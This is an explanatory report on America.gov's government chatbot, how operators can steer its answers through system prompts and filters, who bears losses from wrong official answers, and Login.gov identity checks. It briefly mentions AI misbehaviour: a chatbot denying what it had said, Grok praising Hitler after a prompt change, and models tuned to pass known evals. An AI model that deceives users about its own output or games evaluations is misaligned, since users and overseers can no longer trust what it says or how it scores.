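| Wednesday, late afternoon | 2020 election, 6 January attack, Obama's birthplace | Answered | Lotz |

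The two reports about inflation can both be right because the questions were worded differently. Dale asked whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, while the other question was about Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Wording also made a difference in Florida, where one of Lotz's colleagues asked who won the election and then what federal sources say about who won, and got different responses.

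Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests since the first week, so it is unclear how the site handles the same questions in December.

Officials neither confirmed nor denied a change. The White House said the site "will continue to be updated" with accurate federal information. An unnamed official added that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about guardrails. In February, officials had also not explained what guardrails applied to Grok on the NDS's nutrition site, Government Executive (2026) reported.

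Some headlines went further than the evidence. Fortune ran AP's report under a headline that began *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) and went on to blame the White House for making the chatbot stop saying so. The report itself doesn't establish who changed anything.

### Five ways to change an answer

An operator can change what an LLM tells people without retraining it. Take the question "Who won the 2020 election?"

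The operator chooses which pages the software may search. If GSA removed the National Archives page, the chatbot would have to use another page or reply that it had found nothing. Outdated pages can also distort answers unintentionally. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reported that the chatbot called Trump a "former President" at launch, and an outdated page may be the reason.

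Operators begin every conversation with a text called a system prompt, which visitors can't see. Adding one sentence to it, such as "Do not discuss past elections", could change replies across the country almost at once. The LLM still has to determine which questions the sentence covers, so it may answer some borderline questions and refuse others.

A simple question filter checks for words such as "election" before the question reaches the LLM. A more flexible filter uses a second AI model to score how political the question is. When a filter blocks a question, the visitor typically gets a prewritten refusal.

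Another filter can check the finished reply before the visitor sees it. It could block the reply to "Who took the oath of office on 20 January 2021?", a question that a search for the word "election" would miss.

The choice of model can affect what the chatbot says, because Gemini and Grok may follow the same instruction differently. An operator can also send more questions to the model whose behavior it prefers.

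The refusals don't look like the result of removing sources. The chatbot replied that the subject was political, not that it had found no information, and the electoral count was back in its answers the next day. The wording of the refusals also varied. One ruled out "analysis of past elections" and another "political commentary, including election results". This variation fits an LLM that writes its own refusals from an instruction better than a filter with one fixed sentence. But a filter could choose from several sentences, or use the LLM to write one.

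There are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, told Lotz that questions close to an LLM's threshold for being too political might get a different response each time by chance. He also suggested that the two models, or stored replies, could explain the differences.

Chance alone is a weak explanation for Lotz's own results. She asked about three subjects in the morning and got three refusals, then got three answers in the afternoon. Suppose each reply was independently a refusal with probability r. The chance of that exact sequence is

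r³ × (1 − r)³,

which is largest when r is ½, and even then is only 1/64, or about 1.6%. This overstates the case somewhat, because journalists write about striking patterns and not about dull ones. Still, it suggests that something about the system changed during the day.

Stored replies could explain why people got different results at the same moment. The hash that labels a stored reply normally changes if even one letter of the question changes. Unless the software removes such differences first, "Who won the 2020 election?" and "who won the 2020 election?" count as separate questions. One visitor could then get an answer stored before a change while another got a new refusal. This overlap would last at most two hours, so stored replies can't explain refusals that came and went over a day and a half.

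The best guess is that somebody changed the instructions or a filter, probably more than once, and that the new rule worked unevenly. The evidence can't distinguish either change from a switch between models. It also doesn't show who made a change or why, and it would look the same whether an engineer panicked at the first screenshots or the West Wing gave an order. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the results could be a matter of probability, but that guardrails could also be shaping the output to suit the president or his party.

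Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, because an LLM's statements about itself are unreliable. It told Axios that it couldn't share its "internal instructions", which suggests that it has some, as nearly every such system does. But *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reports that the chatbot would recite its version of the poem and then deny having done so.

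### What the public can check afterwards

When an ordinary government page changes, readers can compare the old and new versions. For example, *Find What You Need with USA.gov*, preserved in a government-hosted archive of the 2023 site, said that the search box returned results only from government web pages, and anyone can compare that statement with the current version. GOV.UK editors also add a dated public note when they substantially change a page. They don't have to add one for a minor edit, so a reader who suspects an unannounced change still needs an archived copy.

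These records don't prevent political pressure. The CDC publicly changed its page on autism and vaccines, but critics could quote the old and new sentences side by side, and nobody could attribute the difference to chance.

America.gov's replies leave much less of a record. A web archive can save the home page, but it doesn't normally save what the chatbot would have told a particular visitor at a particular time. The reply appears on the visitor's screen and perhaps stays briefly in the site's storage. The public record of the September changes therefore consists mostly of journalists' screenshots and quotations. These are convincing because several newsrooms independently found the same pattern, but the story attracted them because it involved a famous president and an easy question. If an instruction changed how the chatbot described appeals against a benefit decision, probably nobody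 would have a screenshot from before the change.

### Whether it should answer political questions

There are good reasons to keep a service assistant out of politics. A passport clerk wouldn't discuss the 2020 election with people in line, and few visitors need the chatbot to. Any reply on a divisive subject may also put off people who came for help with Medicare. And if a chatbot can comment on politics, the administration that controls its instructions can make it repeat the president's claims. Critics who enjoyed the launch-day answers should probably worry about this more than about refusals, because a false official answer would do more damage than no answer.

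The argument against the refusals is that the questions were mostly about facts the government publishes. The National Archives holds the electoral count, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes grocery prices every month. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted in The Straits Times, said the first-day answers generally relied on government records even where these contradicted Trump. When an official site stops giving such answers just after they embarrassed the president, people have reason to wonder what else it leaves out. That doubt can spread to subjects where they do need the site, such as vaccines.

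Both positions can be tested against the rule the chatbot gave Lotz: "I do not provide campaign or party information or political commentary." The rule clearly covers "Which party is better for farmers?" and advice on how to vote. It doesn't cover the price of eggs, Obama's birthplace or the certified result of an election that ended six years ago. The House's votes to impeach Trump are also official records. His felony convictions are harder to judge, because they came from a New York court and a federal site might reasonably leave them to the state. But that would be a limit on sources, whereas the chatbot called the question political.

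The rule is sensible, but it doesn't justify most of the refusals. One refusal fell under the rule only because "election results" were listed as political commentary, even though the National Archives publishes them.

A stricter rule, under which the chatbot answered only questions about services, would be easier to defend, but it would have to be stated in advance and applied evenly. Stan's screenshot of the home page shows a chat box with the words "Ask anything". To check whether the rule was applied evenly, a tester could ask whether grocery prices rose under Biden and then ask the same question about Trump. If the chatbot answered only the first, the refusal would protect Trump. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

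### What the "woke AI" order requires

In *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering*, the blogger robcruise (2026) contrasted the refusals with the administration's own rules requiring truthful AI. The main one is an executive order on "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful when people ask for facts and that are neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

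The order may not cover an instruction to avoid facts that embarrass the president, even though such an instruction appears to break both of its principles. Agencies enforce the order through terms in their contracts with AI companies, but here the operator may have added the instruction after buying the model. It is also unclear which terms apply to America.gov's models. The requirement to be truthful may not apply to refusals, since a refusal isn't a false statement. The neutrality principle would fit better if someone could show that the refusals favored one side.

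Members of the public can't sue to enforce the order. The America.gov order's promise of accurate, reliable and transparent AI is more relevant because it applies to the government's own use of AI, but that order doesn't define transparency.

### How to make changes visible

GSA could start by publishing the system prompt and the list of subjects the filters block. xAI published the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Outsiders could see that xAI had recently added a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, and that it then deleted the line. But xAI later blamed other instructions, in code that ran before the bot's own, so a prompt published by GSA would be useful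 only if it included everything the model receives.

Publishing filters in full could help people get around them. GSA could keep the security rules private and still publish a hash of the complete instructions after each change. Outsiders would then know when the instructions changed but not how, and an inspector with access to the text could later confirm that nobody had swapped it.

A change log would show the reason. The entry for 29 September might have read "stopped answering questions about past elections", with the time, the office that approved the change and the date of the next review. A Freedom of Information Act request to GSA might produce similar details, but it could take months, and the act may not cover a White House team like the NDS.

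The third measure is a public set of test questions, each with a known answer on an official page. Political tests of chatbots often use opinion quizzes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used them but acknowledged that they oversimplify people's beliefs and can't fully capture long conversations. Questions such as "How many electoral votes did each candidate receive in 2020?" avoid the first problem because they have a documented answer. Software could ask each of 200 such questions 20 times a day, with stored replies switched off, and publish every response. This would cost about $22 a day at the rate Alaska's court chatbot could cost to run, 11 cents per 20 questions.

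The National Design Studio (NDS) presumably knows how to run such tests, since in May it published a post about its earlier AI site, 250.gov, and tagged it "Evals", the industry's word for them. Operators can adjust a chatbot to do well on questions they know are coming. An independent body such as GAO could therefore keep a second set of questions secret, compare the chatbot's scores on the two sets, and release the old secret questions each time it wrote new ones.

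## Who bears the cost of a wrong official answer

Most people who acted on a wrong answer from America.gov would have to bear the loss themselves, because US courts almost never hold the federal government to an official's mistaken advice. A log of changes and a public set of test questions could show that the site had given wrong answers, but would not compensate anyone who had already acted on one.

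Suppose a user named Ruth is 70 and gets a Social Security retirement benefit. Her first marriage lasted 12 years, and she remarried at 62. When her former husband dies, she asks America.gov whether she can claim anything on his record, and the chatbot replies that her remarriage rules it out. Remarriage usually does rule out a claim while the former spouse is alive, but someone who remarried at 60 or later can still claim after the former spouse dies. The chatbot has answered from the wrong page.

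The survivor's benefit would have raised Ruth's income by $500 a month. She learns about it from a friend 18 months later and applies. Social Security can pay her for up to six months before the application, so she has lost 12 × $500 = $6,000.

### The wheat farmers

If a private company had misled Ruth, she might be able to use estoppel, a legal doctrine that stops a party from going back on what it led someone to believe. That person must have reasonably relied on the belief and lost something as a result. For example, if an insurer's agent assures a farmer that his policy covers his barn, the insurer may have to pay when the barn burns down, even if the small print excludes barns.

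The leading modern case on whether this works against the government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied for federal insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee, which acted as the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's agent, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had been planted with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted their application. Drought destroyed most of the wheat in July. The corporation then refused to pay, because a regulation it had published in the Federal Register that February excluded reseeded wheat.

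An Idaho jury awarded the farmers their loss on all 460 acres, and the state's supreme court agreed. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision five to four. Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed they were insured, and he assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But he quoted an older opinion that "Men must turn square corners when they deal with the Government" and held that a regulation in the Federal Register binds everyone, including people who have never seen it. He also held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, even if the agent doesn't know it.

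In his dissent, Robert Jackson called it absurd to assume that farmers knew what was in the Federal Register. He wrote that a farmer who read it closely enough to protect himself would never have time to plant anything. He saw "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street," meaning that the government should be held to the same strict standard as the people who deal with it.

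### Charles Richmond's overtime

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court made the rule stricter for people seeking money from the government. Charles Richmond, a Navy welder, had retired on a disability pension because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job. Until 1982, the law required two consecutive years of such earnings, but Congress then reduced this to one.

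Richmond got the chance to work overtime in 1986 and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him about the old two-year rule and gave him a 1981 official form that confirmed it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, compared with an average of $12,494 in the previous four. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal pensions, then stopped his payments for six months, which cost him $3,993.

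A federal appeals court ruled for Richmond, but the Supreme Court reversed 7–2. Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, under which money can leave the Treasury only as a statute allows. The statute denied Richmond a pension for those months, so no court could order OPM to pay it. Otherwise, Kennedy argued, officials who disliked a limit set by Congress could get around it by giving people wrong advice. He also expected that liability would lead agencies to give less advice rather than better advice, and that people who can't afford a lawyer would suffer most.

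John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the Appropriations Clause was irrelevant, because Congress had appropriated money for these pensions and the dispute was about the rules for paying them. Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by William Brennan. Marshall stressed that Richmond had asked the right questions and followed the answers. He also noted that such claims had been possible for almost 30 years without noticeably draining the Treasury.

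The evidence in the opinions supports Marshall's argument about cost better than Kennedy's. Kennedy's rule is still the law, however, and OPM has cited it in rejecting an annual leave claim from someone who had relied on mistaken official advice.

### Ruth's chances

Ruth's case differs from Richmond's because Congress wanted people in her position to have the money, and she met every condition except applying. The same was true of the claimant in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), who left without filing a written application after a Social Security employee wrongly told her that she wasn't eligible. The Supreme Court still refused to make the agency pay for the delay.

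Congress then changed the law in 1989. If "any officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration misinforms people about their eligibility and they fail to apply as a result, the agency must treat them as having applied on the day they received the wrong information, or on the day they became eligible if that is later. If a Social Security clerk had given Ruth the chatbot's answer, she could have recovered the $6,000.

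She probably couldn't if she had asked America.gov. GSA operates the site, and an LLM isn't an officer or employee of any agency. Her lawyer could argue that a chatbot built to answer for every agency should count as an employee of each one, but no court appears to have ruled on this. She would have a better case if the chatbot had accurately repeated an error that Social Security's staff had made on the agency's website. But under the agency's regulations, she must have asked the agency itself a specific question, and her word alone isn't sufficient proof.

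A shared government portal makes this gap more common. The board that first heard Richmond's appeal pointed out that the officials who misinformed him worked for the Navy, and that OPM would presumably have told him the correct rule. On America.gov, the agency that runs the chatbot almost never decides the claim.

Ruth's other options are poor. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over many kinds of negligence by its employees, but not over misrepresentation. Congress can also pass a private bill to help one person or a small group, as it did for some servicemen who had joined the wrong retirement plan because of official advice, but few members would sponsor one over $6,000.

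The outcome is less certain when the person harmed isn't seeking money from the Treasury, such as when a wrong answer makes somebody miss an immigration deadline. The Supreme Court in *Richmond* left open whether estoppel could ever apply there. Its earlier opinions had suggested that "affirmative misconduct" by officials might be enough, but an unintentional software error probably wouldn't be.

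### Why Air Canada had to pay

A customer won a small claims case against the operator of a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

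Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada was still liable even though the chatbot's reply linked to the correct page, since customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the reply, won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

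The Air Canada decision does not apply to GSA. Rivers found that Air Canada had a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer, but Ruth bought nothing from GSA. The successful claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, which the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes. Air Canada could refund its own money, while a federal agency needs permission from Congress to pay. Frankfurter made much the same distinction in 1947, when he assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay for the wheat.

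### Promises and complaints in the UK

British law gives somewhat more protection to people in Ruth's position. Courts can enforce a "legitimate expectation" when a public body has made a clear promise and breaking it would be an abuse of power. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular care home for as long as she chose. But courts are reluctant to make a public body exceed its legal powers, and a chatbot's answer to an anonymous question is a much weaker basis for a claim than a promise to a known person.

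A complaint is the more practical route. Someone misled by a department can complain to it and then ask a member of Parliament to refer the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The ombudsman can recommend compensation for poor administration even if nobody broke the law.

The government doesn't have to pay, though. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women whom officials had not properly told about the rise in the state pension age, and ministers refused to pay that December.

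### How simple answers depart from the law

Federal agencies' scripted tools raised this problem before LLMs did. In *Automated Agencies* (2023), Blank and Osofsky surveyed automated legal guidance across the federal government and compared the most advanced tools' answers with the law. In fall 2021 they also held ten interviews with officials from agencies that had well-developed tools and from GSA, which had supported such projects. They did not interview users, so the study provides better evidence of how answers differ from the law than of how often people act on them.

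In one example, a car salesman wants to deduct the cost of an MBA from his taxable income. He answers some yes-or-no questions in the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant and is told that he can, but not that courts have decided such cases both ways.

Simplification can also cost people money they were entitled to keep. The parents of a college swimmer ask whether her scholarship is taxable, and the assistant replies that it is, because she has to take part in meets. But the IRS ruled in 1977 that an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would let the student keep it even if she couldn't compete, and the assistant never asks whether that applies. Unlike the salesman, who would learn of his error in an audit, the parents might pay the tax and never discover theirs.

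Blank and Osofsky point out in *Automating Federal Agencies* that if the salesman loses, he may owe a penalty as well as the tax, even though he followed the government's own tool. One common defense against tax penalties applies only if he relied on a source from an official list, and the assistant isn't on it.

The officials in the interviews were not very worried. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because staff had vetted all of it and the tool could at worst show the wrong vetted answer. Some thought people weren't really relying on the tools, although the tax assistant received more than five million visits in 2020. Nobody vets an LLM's wording in advance, so the first official's argument doesn't apply to it. But an LLM could also do better than the old tools, for instance by asking the salesman why he wants the degree and warning him that courts disagree.

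The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted 20 nonbinding recommendations based on the study in June 2022. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that answers that seem personal can lead people to rely on them too much. It advises agencies on when to use such tools, how to keep them accurate and up to date, and how to make sure users understand their limits. Another recommendation was to let users download a record of the exchange, which the tax assistant had not previously offered.

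The two professors go further, proposing that when a tool gives everyone the same statement, people should be able to hold the agency to it unless it conflicts with the law. When the answer depends on what users enter about themselves, the professors would let people use it only as a defense against penalties, because users could otherwise shape their input to get the answer they want. Almost everything America.gov writes depends on what the user typed, so its answers would rarely bind an agency under these proposals.

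### What disclaimers and links can do

America.gov's links and its refusals to give some kinds of advice encourage users to check its answers, but leave the risk with them. Checking might not have helped Ruth. The link would probably have led to a page about people whose former spouses are still alive, where she would have read that remarriage usually ends the claim and become more confident in the wrong answer.

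A disclaimer also does little for the government in court, since Ruth would probably lose even without one. It is mainly useful if it changes what users do, and the evidence for that is discouraging. Some people in GDS's first trial ignored the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK, and America.gov's users might do the same. It is also awkward for the government to blame people for believing a site where it told them to start.

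Blank and Osofsky suggest a plain warning that people may not be able to hold the agency to an answer. That would be honest, but a more useful warning would appear whenever the chatbot tells someone they don't qualify for a benefit: "Only the Social Security Administration can decide this, and applying is free." Ruth would then have known she could still apply. More ineligible people would also apply, and agency staff would have to spend time turning them down.

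### Ways to share the loss

GSA could add a button that downloads the whole conversation with the date, the links and a digital signature, which would show whether anyone had altered the text. Moffatt won his case with a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake. Asking America.gov the same question again proves little because its answers can change within hours.

Saved answers seem to conflict with the site's promise not to keep conversations. Giving the user a signed copy avoids most of this conflict, because GSA then needs to keep only the key that verifies it. But few people save an answer they have no reason to doubt. On a shared computer, the file could also reveal a question about a divorce or an illness to the next user.

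When GSA discovers an error, it could tell the people who received the wrong answer, but this is impossible if it keeps neither their questions nor their contact details. It could instead post corrections on a public page, but hardly anyone would read it. Jackson made the same complaint about the Federal Register.

A better option is to let users leave an email address to receive corrections on a subject, such as survivor's benefits, and to delete the address after two years. GSA would then hold a list of people interested in each subject. That is fairly harmless for passports but much less so for immigration or disability, where people might reasonably fear that another agency would ask for the list.

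The IRS could waive penalties for people who reasonably followed an official chatbot. Since October 2021, it has had a similar policy for taxpayers who rely in good faith on its published FAQs. The cost would be modest. If a wrong answer led somebody to underpay by $4,000, the IRS would give up the standard 20% penalty of $800 but still collect the $4,000 and interest. Penalty relief would not help Ruth, who lost a benefit.

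**A protected filing date.** Congress could extend the 1989 Social Security rule to official chatbots and to other benefits. Suppose America.gov answers ten million benefit questions a year, wrongly discourages one person in a thousand from applying, and a tenth of those people each lose $6,000. The bill would be

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $6,000 = $6 million.

These numbers are invented, and the total would be ten times as high if the chatbot discouraged one person in a hundred. But Congress had already decided that these people should get this money, so the rule would mostly stop the government from saving money through its own mistakes.

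Kennedy's warning about liability is still a fair objection. An operator can make a chatbot more cautious by changing a few lines of instructions, and New York's bot left many reasonable questions unanswered after the city tightened its limits. Limiting the remedy to a filing date would reduce the pressure to be cautious, because the money would come from the benefit program rather than GSA's budget. Agencies would also have to identify and reject false claims, which would be much easier if applicants had a signed copy of each answer they received.

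## Signing in: Login.gov and GOV.UK Verify

Ruth could ask America.gov about her survivor's benefit without giving her name, but Social Security can't show her a record or pay her until it knows who she is. That takes two checks. Identity proofing confirms that an account holder is who they say they are, and ideally happens only once. Authentication confirms on every visit that the person signing in is the one who opened the account. Login.gov does both, and the White House wants almost every federal website with a sign-in to offer it.

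### Opening an account

Suppose Ruth goes to Social Security's website and chooses to sign in with Login.gov. She enters an email address, clicks the link emailed to her, and sets a password. She also picks a second factor, something a thief would need besides the password. Login.gov's *Our Privacy Act statement* gives the examples of a code sent by text message and a USB security key.

A code sent by text message protects a user if somebody guesses her password, but not if she enters the code on a fake website that passes it to the real one within seconds. A security key protects her in both cases because it works only with the real site's web address. Signing in by unlocking her phone with her face or fingerprint does too. Login.gov's *Press kit* lists these two methods as resistant to phishing and text messages as standard.

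Login.gov now knows that someone controls an email address and a phone, but not that she is Ruth. Proofing has four more steps:

1. Ruth photographs her driver's license, and software checks whether it looks genuine. Since August 2025 she could use a passport instead, which helps people who don't drive but not those applying for their first passport.
2. If the agency wants the stricter form of proofing, she takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on the document.
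3. She enters her Social Security number, and Login.gov checks her details against outside records.
4. She confirms a phone number that those records connect with her, or waits for a letter containing a code.

Much of Login.gov's identity checking happens outside the government. GAO found that Login.gov shares users' personal information with several private vendors to verify their identities. Nevins, a legal scholar, objects to its reliance on the data broker LexisNexis. *Login.gov and the Uncertain Early Life of America's National Digital ID* (Nevins, 2025) argues that Login.gov has become a nationwide digital ID without the public debate one would expect, because technical terms and confidential contracts obscure the change.

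After the checks, Login.gov asks for Ruth's password again and uses it to encrypt her verified details. It then sends Social Security an account identifier, her email address and any details the agency requested and she agreed to share, such as her name, date of birth and Social Security number. It normally doesn't send her selfie or the picture of her license. Social Security still has to find Ruth in its own files and decide what she may see there.

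### Where people get stuck

Ruth could fail several of these steps without doing anything wrong. If she changed her name when she remarried, her license may not match Social Security's records. If her phone is on her husband's plan, the records may not link the number to her. Glare can make a license unreadable, and a ten-year-old photo may not look much like her. Vought's memo mentions young people and Americans living abroad, who may have few official records for Login.gov to check.

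People who fail the online identity check can often take their documents to one of thousands of post offices. This is a decent fallback for people who have transport and time to make the trip.

GSA does not appear to publish a current pass rate for Login.gov. The closest public evidence is a 2024 study by Kaniz Fatima, Michael Schuckers and colleagues, who tested five commercial products for GSA on 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, at similar rates across demographic groups. Others did worse overall or had uneven results across groups. One rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often.

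At a false rejection rate of 10.5%, the check would wrongly reject 105,000 of a million genuine people. If the attempts were independent, about 11,000 people (0.105² × 1,000,000) would still be rejected after a second try. But an old photo or a poor camera is the same on both attempts, so the real number would probably be much higher.

Getting back into an account is another problem. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026), published in August, reports more than 180 million accounts and 500 million sign-ins a year, or fewer than three per account. Someone who signs in that rarely may have a new phone number by the next visit. According to the roadmap, Login.gov recently simplified account recovery and is working on a way to merge duplicate accounts. Because some people have duplicates, Login.gov has fewer users than accounts.

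### The missing face check

Congress ordered a single sign-on for federal websites in December 2015 and gave agencies a year to adopt it. GSA opened Login.gov in 2017, after the deadline. The number of accounts grew quickly once larger agencies joined. Biometric Update's *Single sign-on Login.gov accounts grow in US* reported 70 million accounts in August 2023, up from 47 million a year earlier. All Cabinet agencies eventually used the service for at least one program, according to GSA's *U.S. General Services Administration announces all Cabinet agencies are now using Login.gov*, but one program is limited adoption for a department with dozens of websites.

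The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, grades proofing by identity assurance level (IAL). Under the version then in force, IAL2 required comparing the applicant's face or another physical trait with the identity document. Without that comparison, a thief with a stolen license and its owner's Social Security number has a much better chance of passing.

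In March 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that Login.gov had never made this comparison, although its officials had told other agencies that the service met IAL2. TechRadar's *US federal government websites now offering face recognition to login* reports that a third party compared identification cards instead. GSA had billed agencies more than $10 million for services that included the supposed IAL2 proofing. It had also used misleading language in winning $187 million from a federal technology fund.

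Login.gov's managers hesitated to use face matching because they reasonably worried that it would wrongly reject more people from some racial groups. Fatima and colleagues later found that one product did. But the managers could have told agencies that the service fell short of IAL2 and let them decide whether to add their own checks. An agency paying out benefits needed to know that it was accepting a higher risk of fraud.

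GSA announced face matching about a year after the inspector general's report. Biometric Update reported that the Kantara Initiative, a nonprofit that assesses identity services, later certified the new version for IAL2. GSA also kept a less strict version that doesn't require a selfie. People who verified their identity that way may have to do so again when an agency requires IAL2.

GAO found in October 2024 that 21 of the 24 largest agencies used Login.gov for identity proofing. Sixteen reported better operations and seven reported lower costs. But twelve complained that it did not follow NIST's guidelines, nine had technical problems and eight were unsure what it would cost. A separate GAO review compared Login.gov with commercial services. Its only recommendation, which GSA agreed with, was that GSA demonstrate that it fully follows its policy of testing data backups. More than 700 sites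 and services use Login.gov, so a failed backup could lock people out of all of them.

### What M-26-18 requires

The Biden administration considered requiring agencies to use Login.gov. Government Executive (2023) reported on a draft order that would have required the busiest public services to draw up plans to add it. The mandate was later dropped from a cybersecurity order, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov’s future uncertain amid government upheaval*. In 2025, the Trump administration closed 18F, the GSA team that had helped build the service.

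OMB then issued the mandate in memorandum M-26-18 of 31 August 2026. The memorandum requires agencies to offer Login.gov for authentication on public websites where individuals sign in for themselves. If a site also needs identity proofing, the agency must use Login.gov for that too, unless it determines that Login.gov doesn't suit the service's users, risks or operations.

These are the main deadlines, counted from the date of the memo:

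| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Agencies | List all public websites that have a sign-in |
| 29 December 2026 | NIST | Publish help for agencies in assessing identity risks |
| 27 February 2027 | GSA | Publish a guide to best practices and report on reusable digital credentials, such as proof of veteran status |
| 28 April 2027 | Agencies | Assess each service's risks and choose how strict its checks should be |
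| 31 August 2027 | Agencies | Offer Login.gov on the sites of "high-impact" services, or explain why they can't |
| End of February 2028 | Agencies | Report how many people use each sign-in on those sites and how well it performs |
| 31 August 2028 | Agencies | Offer Login.gov on all other covered sites, or explain why they can't |

The last deadline is almost 12 years after the one Congress set. An agency that misses it must send OMB and congressional committees a notice that its head has personally certified. This may be the most effective part of the memo, because few Cabinet secretaries will want to sign a statement explaining why their department's website can't use Login.gov, which has existed since 2017.

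The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. So are sites used only by organizations or by people acting for somebody else. Without a proper arrangement for such people, a daughter who manages her mother's Medicare may end up using her mother's password.

Agencies may still offer commercial sign-in services to people Login.gov can't serve well, or where dropping them would burden a significant group of existing users. They must phase out other commercial services and make Login.gov the default for new accounts. The exception for existing users could be very large. ID.me claims in *Simple, secure login* that it had more than 172 million members and served 22 federal agencies as of July 2026. Social Security and the IRS could both argue that millions of people already depend on ID.me.

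The memo also warns agencies against demanding more proof than a service's risks justify. It recommends monitoring pass rates, abandoned attempts and completion times, and weighing them against fraud. Agencies report to OMB, but the memo does not require them to publish the reports.

Login.gov got a new leader just before the memo came out. FedScoop's *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use* (2026) reported that Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, would be its acting head alongside his Treasury job and two other GSA titles. According to Konkel's *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* (2026), the NDS has been helping to redesign the service since the summer, while GSA decides which changes to make.

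### GOV.UK Verify missed its targets

The UK had earlier tried a universal sign-on with a different design. GOV.UK Verify, which GDS opened fully in 2016, let people choose one of several private companies, such as Experian, the Post Office or Barclays, to verify their identity. A central hub passed the result to the government department. The company didn't learn which service the person wanted, and the department didn't learn which company had verified them.

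The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government's spending, investigated Verify in March 2019 and compared its results with GDS's forecasts:

| | Forecast | February 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Successful identity checks | 90% | 48% |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |

The 48% figure overstated Verify's success because it left out people who gave up before finishing. Only 38% of Universal Credit claimants could prove their identity online through Verify, so most had to go back to staff, even though the service was designed to help people claim benefits on their own.

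Departments also had little reason to depend on Verify. The tax authority kept its own system, the Government Gateway, and people could access at least 11 of Verify's 19 services in other ways. Low use made costs hard to reduce. GDS had spent at least £154 million by the end of 2018, and its estimate of the benefits over four years fell from £873 million to £217 million. The government closed Verify in 2023.

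Login.gov is in a stronger position than Verify was. It already has far more accounts than Verify ever did, and the memo telling agencies to use it is firmer than Verify's approach of asking departments to join, even though the memo allows exceptions. Login.gov can also make it easier for agencies to find a person's file, because it can pass on a Social Security number. Verify gave departments a name, address and date of birth, which might match two people or nobody. A Social Security number also makes it easier to combine one person's records from different agencies.

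Verify's replacement, GOV.UK One Login, works more like Login.gov. GDS runs the account and hires suppliers for parts of the identity checks. By late 2025, One Login had about 12 million users and around 100 services. Company directors had to start proving their identities that November, most of them through One Login. Making the checks mandatory solves the problem of low use, but it doesn't help people who can't pass them.

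One Login has also had security problems. In 2025 Computer Weekly reported a whistleblower's warnings about how GDS controlled access to the system, and a simulated attack that March gained privileged access without setting off alarms. At the time, One Login fully met only 21 of the 39 outcomes in the government's own cybersecurity framework. It also temporarily lost its certification as an identity service after a supplier's certificate lapsed. The government defended the system's security, citing regular testing. None of this shows that criminals got in, but a weakness in a shared sign-in exposes every service behind it, whereas a breach at one of Verify's companies would have affected only that company's customers.

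### The sign-in behind America.gov

The purpose section of Executive Order 14432 describes America.gov as a place "through which an individual may sign in", but Bureaucracy Times points out that officials at the launch stressed that signing in was optional. Section 4(b) of the order makes Login.gov the site's sign-in service, and section 5(b)(iii) requires agencies to complete the integration that M-26-18 calls for.

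Mary Bati of the NDS told Fed Gov Today that integrating Login.gov is "one of the biggest things" in the second phase, FedScoop reported. At the launch, Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, presented a plan for people to prove their identity through Login.gov and pass the result to his agency, Social Security and Veterans Affairs.

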